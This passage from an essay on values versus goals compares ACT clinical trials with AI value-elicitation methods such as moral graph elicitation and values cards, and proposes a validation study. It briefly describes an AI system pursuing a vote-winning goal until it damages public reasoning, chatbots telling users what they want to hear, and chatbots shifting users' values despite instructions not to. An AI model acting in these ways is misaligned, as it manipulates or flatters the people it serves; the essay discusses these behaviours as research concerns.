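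The review also left out unpublished theses, so it couldn't have included Kaye's discouraging results, which had been available for four years by the time of the search. The study with the clearest success, among those comparing values plus goals with goals alone, was published in a journal under a confident title, while Kaye's stayed in a university repository. Anyone who reads only the journals may get too favourable an impression.

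### If it helps, what does that prove?

Some evidence suggests that values work can make goal-setting more useful, but not enough to rely on. Chase and colleagues found a surprisingly good result that needs replicating, and Davies and colleagues found a smaller one that missed their own threshold. Kaye found nothing encouraging. A therapist who likes to begin with values takes little risk, since the exercises are short and clients have usually come for help. A university considering such an exercise for every new student should look carefully at how many students left Kaye's.

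The studies also measured outcomes that ACT regards as secondary. A person can live by their values and still get mediocre grades or feel suspicious of other people. None of the trials that compared values plus goals with goals alone tested whether the values group acted more in line with their values, so an ACT therapist could fairly say that the trials measured the wrong outcomes.

Chase and colleagues called their paper *Values are not just goals*, but these trials wouldn't establish that even if every one had gone as they hoped. Adding values could help even if values are themselves goals. Höchli and colleagues would also expect students to work harder after connecting this week's revision to a goal further up the hierarchy, so a trial in which values plus goals beats goals alone wouldn't show whether their view or ACT's is right.

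The exercise may also work for more ordinary reasons. It may help people pick a better goal, as the low match scores in Davies and colleagues' trial suggest. If so, any method that made people stop and think before choosing might work equally well. The exercise may also put people in a good mood, or make them take the process more seriously because they have spent longer on it.

If adding values work to goal setting made no difference, that wouldn't show that values and goals are the same thing either. People in the goals-only group might choose goals that serve their values without any prompting, and then the two groups would do equally well however different values and goals are.

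An experiment that Rahal and Gon summarise comes a little closer, because it gave people different reasons for doing the same thing. Katz, Catane and Yovel (2016) had 123 students in Israel think of a painful negative belief about themselves and then do some therapeutic tasks. Students who thought of the tasks as a way to promote their values engaged with them more than students who thought of them as a way to prevent symptoms. Values may have motivated students more than a goal did, but preventing symptoms is a goal about avoiding something, and people may just find it more motivating to move towards something they want than away from something they fear. A fairer comparison would have used an attractive goal, such as getting a good job.

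Nursing students would suit a trial of this kind. Half could write about qualifying as a nurse, and half about being a careful and kind nurse, which is an aim they can never finish. Both groups would write for the same length of time about something they wanted, then set the same sort of goal for the week's revision. The groups might differ little up to the final exam. ACT's distinctive prediction is about what happens afterwards, when the students who wrote about qualifying have achieved their larger aim and the others still have just as much reason to carry on.

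None of the trials of goals with and without values followed people for long enough to see this. In the trial by Davies and colleagues, 61% of the values group had completed their goals after two weeks. The researchers could have started to look further ahead by sending another questionnaire a month later, to find out whether those who had planned to ring their grandparents every day were still ringing them.

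## What does the clinical record suggest for eliciting values for AI?

Once a nurse has qualified, the goal of qualifying no longer helps her decide how to treat the next patient. Some AI researchers have a similar worry about chatbots, which people consult about homework, abortions and much else that their developers never planned for. These researchers want to interview the public about its values and use the answers to guide AI systems. Like therapists, they therefore have to distinguish values from goals, but with hundreds of people at a time and usually with a chatbot asking the questions.

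### Why not use people's goals?

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that it isn't enough to build AI systems that do what their operators tell them. In their example, a political party asks an AI system to win votes. The system obeys, but competition pushes it towards ever more persuasive campaigns, until it damages the public's ability to work out what is true. Klingefjord and colleagues see goals as strategies for serving values, so a system that pursues goals very hard can drift away from what people cared about. They think values are less risky to pursue because each one applies only in certain contexts, though a system could still take a value too far within those contexts.

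*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to institutions. For example, a person wants to feel connected to friends, the platform counts this as a daily active user, and investors see quarterly revenue. The paper also criticises two common ways of recording what people want. A list of preferences doesn't show whether someone put career before family out of ambition or because of social pressure. Free text can be ambiguous, since a slogan such as "Family Values" may express a value, loyalty to a group or a view about child welfare.

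One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which are structured records with rules about what can count as a value. One possible rule excludes anything a person wants only as a means to something else, such as wealth. Proponents acknowledge that these models are still mostly theoretical.

All this is a good reason to ask what a goal is for, as therapists already do, but a weaker reason to leave the goal out of the record.

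### From a slogan to a values card

The main worked example is moral graph elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues developed at the Meaning Alignment Institute with support from OpenAI. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they start by defining values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are "not merely instrumental". Suppose a woman is choosing a restaurant where she can reconnect with a dear friend. She checks that it is open, and that it is intimate enough for the conversation she wants. Both are criteria, but only intimacy reflects something she cares about beyond the practicalities of choosing a restaurant.

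A values card makes a value more concrete by listing what a person says they pay attention to when choosing by it, under a title and a short summary. Two people who both say they value honesty can have different cards, because one may attend to the limits of the evidence and the other to how a listener could misunderstand them. Like ACT's adverbs, the cards describe ways of doing something, and they are much more informative than the word "honesty".

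A chatbot conducts the interviews. Each participant picks one of three questions that somebody might put to ChatGPT. One comes from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and one from someone asking which weapons the rioters of January 6th used. The chatbot asks what ChatGPT should consider when it replies. People usually answer with goals, norms, rules or slogans, so the chatbot has four ways to follow up:

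- It can ask what the person pays attention to when choosing by the value they are describing.
- If they have given a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is there to make possible.
- If they can't answer, it can ask about a time when they lived by this value or a similar one.
- If no such time comes to mind, it can ask about somebody they admire for living by the value, and what that person would pay attention to.

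An ACT therapist would recognise much of this. Asking what good a rule makes possible is close to Harris's question about what a goal is in the service of. Asking about a past moment resembles the sweet spot exercise, except that the person isn't asked to close their eyes.

The chatbot's instructions then tell it to check that the person's criteria are not just means to some other end. After that, it produces a card, which the person can edit. If someone else's card already seems to express the same value, the person sees that card instead.

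GPT-4, the OpenAI model that also ran the interviews, helps build the moral graph by writing stories about someone moving from one value to another. Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser. If most say yes, the graph gains an arrow between the two values' cards for that context. The cards that do best overall could guide a model.

### What the trial measured

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to be representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants took a median of 15 minutes. They report that 97% of participants reached a values card, including people who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", and that 89.1% felt well represented by the process. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

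Participants also saw cards from scenarios they hadn't chosen, and could select any they thought would be wise to apply in their own. They selected these 38.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for cards from their own scenario. Klingefjord and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the values generalise to new situations. Alternatively, many of the cards may be agreeable enough to suit almost any conversation.

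These are impressive results for 15 minutes with a chatbot, but Klingefjord and colleagues did not measure how often the final instrumental check was right. People reached a card when the chatbot wrote or found one and they went along with it, so the card could still contain a goal rather than a value.

The complete interview in the paper gives some reason for concern. A Christian woman first says that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred and that abortion is murder. When the chatbot asks about her own decisions, she recalls thinking she was pregnant at college and says she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. Later the chatbot asks whether consulting the Bible helps her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She says yes to both, as most people probably would, and the chatbot offers her a card called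 "Religious Adherence".

The chatbot never asks whether she would still consult the Bible if it didn't make her more confident. It may have checked this using her earlier answers, but the transcript doesn't show how. One item on the card is the consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs, which could reflect devotion or fear of punishment. The card also leaves out the unborn child, whose life was her first concern. She accepted the card as an account of what she valued, but only for use with fellow Christians.

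Edelman and colleagues later describe the values from this process as constitutive (part of living well) rather than instrumental. They restate the trial's results but do not measure how many of the cards fit that description.

### Taking the benefits away

Edelman (2021) had already described a more thorough version of the instrumental test for human interviewers in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*. The paper compares three people. A driver watches the road to avoid a crash. An employee speaks carefully because the boss fires anyone who is imprecise. A third person has become more honest with friends and finds that one friendship now feels closer and that the friend is unexpectedly helpful.

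All three get something out of what they do. The driver and the employee would stop if they could have the same benefits without the effort, but the third person has come to see honesty as part of a good friendship. Edelman calls this a claim about parts and wholes instead of causes and effects. Relational frame theory makes nearly the same distinction between hierarchical and causal frames, as with Martin and his knee exercises. The employee's case also shows why the instrumental test is useful, since speaking carefully at work has no end point and so would pass the completion test.

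To find out which kind of case it is, the interviewer asks the person for her reasons, then asks her to imagine that they no longer apply. Would she still open up to her friends if she could magically have the same closeness without doing so? If she had a clone, would she let the clone do it for her? The interviewer can also ask what she pays attention to, because someone acting for a particular result tends to keep checking on it. Edelman reports that these signs "almost always coincide" but gives no data, and does not propose using the interviews on a large scale.

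The *VET Interview Worksheet*, for the Values Elicitation Technique that Edelman taught, has a shorter version: "If any single benefit was removed, would you still choose to live this way?" This is easy to ask, but it would make wealth look like a value, because being rich has so many benefits that a person could lose any one of them and still want the rest. The clone question handles this case better, since few people would insist on earning the money themselves if a clone would earn it and hand it over.

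The clone question is harder to apply to caring for other people. A mother sitting up with a feverish baby might hand him over to a clone who could bring the fever down faster, but that wouldn't mean she cares for him only to lower his temperature. The interviewer would need to ask what she would do once the fever had gone, and she would probably still want to hold him.

Even trained interviewers can misidentify a person's values. In Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Textbook updates* (2021), Edelman tells students that interviewers had sometimes come up with a value that sounded nice or inspiring but didn't belong to the person. The remedy was to check that the person regularly tries to live by the value. *Part of Being*, a checklist for writing values cards, adds checks for internalised norms, clear goals and the wish to meet other people's expectations. Chatbots may need these checks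 even more than human interviewers do, because they tend to tell users what they want to hear.

### Three answers about homework

In the homework scenario, a parent says that a ten-year-old spends all his time at the computer and asks how to make him behave properly. Suppose three participants say what matters here: "get him to finish his homework", "keep the peace at home", and "notice what he is curious about". These answers are invented, but the last is close to "Igniting Curiosity", a real card from the trial.

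| Answer | Completion test | Instrumental test |
|---|---|---|
| Get him to finish it | Goal: tonight's homework has an end | Probably fails, if the parent cares only about marks or avoiding trouble at school |
| Keep the peace at home | Passes: nobody finishes keeping the peace | Depends on what the peace is for |
| Notice what he is curious about | Passes: there is always more to notice | Passes only if the parent would do it without the homework problem |

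"Get him to finish it" is the easiest to sort. The interviewer could ask whether finishing the homework would still matter if the teacher had set it by mistake and nobody would ever look at it. A parent who says no wanted the homework done for what it would bring, but one who says yes might care about keeping promises or seeing things through, which the interviewer should ask about next.

"Keep the peace at home" shows the difference between the tests more clearly. Suppose the boy did his homework at his grandmother's every evening and the house was silent. One parent would be delighted, because she wanted quiet to work. Another would feel something was missing, because by peace she meant how the family treated one another. The completion test gives the same result for both parents, but the instrumental test separates them. Even the second parent's answer isn't yet a value in ACT's sense,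 because peace at home depends partly on the boy. An ACT therapist would ask how she wants to speak to him when he is being difficult.

Noticing the boy's curiosity looks most like a value, since the parent can do it at any moment, whatever he does. But a parent might look for his interests only to find a bribe, such as football statistics to get him through a page of fractions, and a reader couldn't tell this from the wording alone.

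The trial's material has the same ambiguity. To compare "Igniting Curiosity" with a card called "Inspiring Discipline", GPT-4 wrote a story in which the character realises that both were really about achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can be the stronger driver of these. In the story, curiosity is valuable for what it brings. Participants who agreed that the character had become wiser may have been agreeing that curiosity is a better way to get results.

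A researcher can often apply the completion test to a written answer in a few seconds, but the instrumental test usually requires another question because it concerns the person's reasons. Neither test is enough alone, as the examples of Ruth's blood pressure and Tom's funeral arrangements showed. An interviewer who wants values in ACT's sense should use both, and also check whether the answer describes a way of acting.

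### Lessons for the interviewer

The clinical studies weren't about AI, so the lessons that follow are inferences, and some rest on thin evidence.

Therapists who ask an open question about values often get goals in reply, and interviewers should expect the same. Linehan's experience with DBT groups suggests that explaining the difference between values and goals first won't always prevent this. The interviewer has to follow up, as the chatbot in moral graph elicitation does.

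A chatbot based partly on ACT can mistake a goal for a value. *GROW* (Shah, Lalwani and Salam, 2026) describes a coach for university students that goes through the Bull's-Eye survey in conversation and then helps them set SMART goals. In the sample dialogue, a student called Miya says that what matters in her studies is "Being successful and receiving good grades". The coach calls success a strong value and asks her to rate from 1 to 7 how close her actions are to it. An ACT therapist would call good grades a goal and ask what kind of student she wants to be.

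The coach's instructions are partly responsible. They tell it to ask what kind of person the student wants to be "or what matters to you", and the second half of that question is easy to answer with a goal. The next step is the score, so the coach never sorts the answer as a value or a goal. When the coach asks Miya about relationships, she says she wants to put in effort and make time for her people, which is a way of acting. The same student can therefore give a goal in one domain and something like a value in the next, and the coach treats both alike.

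Shah and colleagues tested the coach with 30 students for a week. They looked mainly at usability, well-being and the students' experiences, so the study doesn't show how often this happened. *The Thinking Therapist* (2025) describes small language models trained to deliver ACT, and examines whether reasoning before they reply improves their performance. A model could be a warm and thoughtful therapist and still accept a goal, such as good grades, as a value.

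The drawback of following up is that the interviewer's choice of question affects the answer. Dana's therapist could have reached a different value by asking about the money. A chatbot that interviews thousands of people could steer all of them the same way. Researchers should therefore keep each person's first answer and note which part of it the chatbot asked about.

A chatbot should also follow up when someone names a life domain. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that words such as "family" give a model little to act on, and questionnaires that rate domains have the same problem. If someone says "family" in the homework scenario, the chatbot should treat it as an area of life to explore and ask how they would want to act in it.

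Interviewers should also distinguish between having a value, knowing what it is, and living by it. Some clinical questionnaires mix the last two. Edelman's check that a person regularly lives by a value guards against flattering answers, but it could also exclude someone like Joe, who knows what he values but is too frightened to act on it. The same problem arises in the Christian woman's interview, because the choice she remembered went against the value she now holds. A father who often shouts about homework may have learned better than most people why patience matters. Interviewers should ask him separately what he cares about, how sure he is of it, and what he did last week.

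### When the interview changes the answer

McLoughlin and Roche suspected that rating one's values might change them, and evidence from chatbots now makes this more plausible. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice about three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better job in a city away from their partner. After each dilemma, they completed part of a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values.

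Before writing, 150 of them discussed the second dilemma, but not the others, with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers had told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value. Even so, the people who talked to a chatbot shifted towards putting personal interests ahead of social ones, compared with those who only read. The difference was between 0.31 and 0.43 points on a six-point scale (d = 0.37 to 0.51) and came mainly from higher ratings for achievement and power values. It had almost disappeared by the third dilemma.

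Both groups answered the same questionnaires, so answering them can't explain the difference. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, and the extra time to think may have contributed. Rahman and colleagues also studied advice-giving rather than values interviews, and Schwartz's values are not quite the same as values in ACT. Still, a values card written at the end of a chat may partly record the effect of the chat.

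Elicitation can change people's answers without making the answers worse. Participants in the moral graph trial said they left with a better idea of what mattered to them, and if Hayes and colleagues are right that people construct their values, helping them do so is part of the purpose of elicitation. But a change that fades by the next task is a poor basis for training a model that people will use for months, and the simplest precaution is to ask them again later.

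### What to put in the record

That 89.1% felt well represented is good evidence that people found the process acceptable, which matters because a public that felt misrepresented would have good reason to reject the result. But feeling represented does not show that the sorting was correct. Someone who wants to be rich could feel well represented by a card about getting rich. The salesman who would score highly on the Valuing Questionnaire presents the same problem. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, people's opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how far their priorities had shifted, so satisfaction ratings may miss that kind of influence.

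The clinical work also suggests that a record of someone's values should include their goals and link each goal to a value. Evans and colleagues found that writing about a value helped only when people also set a goal. In Patient Priorities Care, a doctor can do more with a patient's goal of having a Friday lunch with friends than with knowing that he values friendship.

The parent in the homework scenario also wants help tonight. A model that has learned only to notice curiosity might discuss the boy's love of dinosaurs at length and leave the fractions undone. A better record would list finishing the homework as the participant's goal and include what the goal serves, which is the boy's learning, something the participant wants to support with patience. If the homework turned out to be far too hard for him, the model could then suggest speaking to the teacher instead of finding cleverer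 ways to make him finish it.

The links between plans and values also need checking. In Miya's sample dialogue, the coach helps her plan to play the guitar for ten minutes a day. Her reason is that it calms her down. It may be a very good plan, but it doesn't clearly serve anything she had said she valued, such as her studies or making time for her people. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports that guidance and feedback from chatbots improved people's goals and plans without making them more committed to them. Linking a plan to a value might help with commitment, though the clinical trials give only mixed support for that.

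### Advice for somebody else's life

These lessons transfer imperfectly to AI, because therapy clients choose values for their own lives. If Dana decides that patience matters to her, she is the one who has to be patient, and she can change her mind next week. A participant in moral graph elicitation is helping to decide how a model should treat strangers, who took no part in the process and may want something else.

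The Christian woman saw this problem at once. According to her card, ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs, and she objected that she couldn't encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow what she believed was a false religion. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and that the process was about how ChatGPT might interact with her. But the trial was meant to combine people's cards into a shared guide. Her agreement at the end is therefore hard to interpret, because she agreed to a narrower use than the researchers intended.

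Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. They ask people which values they would use themselves in a situation, but the best values for a language model may be different. For example, the "Igniting Curiosity" card lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest, which a parent can watch for but a chatbot exchanging text messages can't.

Rules and outcomes also matter more when the subject is how to treat other people. An ACT therapist is right to wonder whether a client's rule is really a wish for approval, but a rule that a chatbot must not reveal one user's secrets to another is valuable whatever people's motives for supporting it. ACT excludes results that depend on others from values because a client can't control those results, but someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose mainly needs the correct dose, however compassionate the reply is.

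Edelman sets aside one everyday meaning of "values", a vision of what is right for everyone. That makes sense for finding out what gives a person's own life meaning, but people are also entitled to argue about what is right for everyone when deciding how AI should treat the public. The woman who called abortion murder was making a claim about another life, and a card about religious adherence doesn't address that claim. Researchers should record such claims as moral or political views, separately from personal values, and let people debate them openly.

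People who build an AI system from public interviews will encounter values that would harm others, as the therapist of the violent drug dealer did. They can't accept every value people choose, so they will need a fair way to decide which to exclude. Neither the completion test nor the instrumental test can provide one.

### A study to check the sorting

Researchers could test most of these doubts. They could recruit 600 people and give 400 of them a full interview about a scenario such as the homework. The other 200 would at first answer only the opening question. The researchers would save everyone's first answer, along with the final cards.

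A human interviewer who hadn't seen the cards would then ask the 400 what they would do if the benefits they had mentioned disappeared. Two coders would read each person's answers and card without knowing which statements the chatbot had classed as values. For each statement, they would record separately whether it had an end point, whether the person wanted it only as a means, and whether it described a way of acting, a life domain or a rule for everyone. Separate judgements are better than a single one because ACT and Taylor's definition differ on some cases, such as Tom's funeral arrangements. The researchers would report how often the coders agreed before settling their differences.

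This would give the missing error rate for the instrumental check. If about 10% of cards contained mere means, a sample of 400 would estimate that figure to within about three percentage points. The researchers should also search the transcripts for values that the chatbot wrongly discarded, since a very strict check could look accurate simply by discarding a lot.

A month later, a different chatbot would interview all 600 people without showing anyone an earlier card. Coders would judge whether two cards from the same person were more alike than cards from two people who had discussed the same scenario. This would be the first full interview for the 200 people who had answered only the opening question. If their cards differed systematically from those of the other 400, the earlier interview had probably changed what people said.

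Finally, the researchers would test whether the cards predict people's judgements about new cases. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) is a precedent. Its participants played a role-playing game designed to bring out their privacy values, and a few days later answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer for a discount. The study compared these answers with a language model's predictions.

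A values interview could be tested by whether it helps predict people's choices in a new case, such as one about a girl who wants to give up the piano. Participants would choose between two replies a chatbot could give her father. A separate model would predict each person's choices four times, using the card from their interview, their first answer, the card together with their goals, and the card of someone else who had discussed the same scenario. The interview would have added nothing useful for prediction if the card did no better than the first answer. If the card did no better than the other person's, it would have captured little that was particular to the participant, even if they felt well represented by it.

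Researchers should ask participants what they would do in their own lives in half the new cases, and how a chatbot should advise someone else in the other half. If the cards predicted only the choices about participants' own lives, the interviews would have revealed something about how people want to live, but the researchers would still have to ask participants how they want an AI system to treat everyone else.
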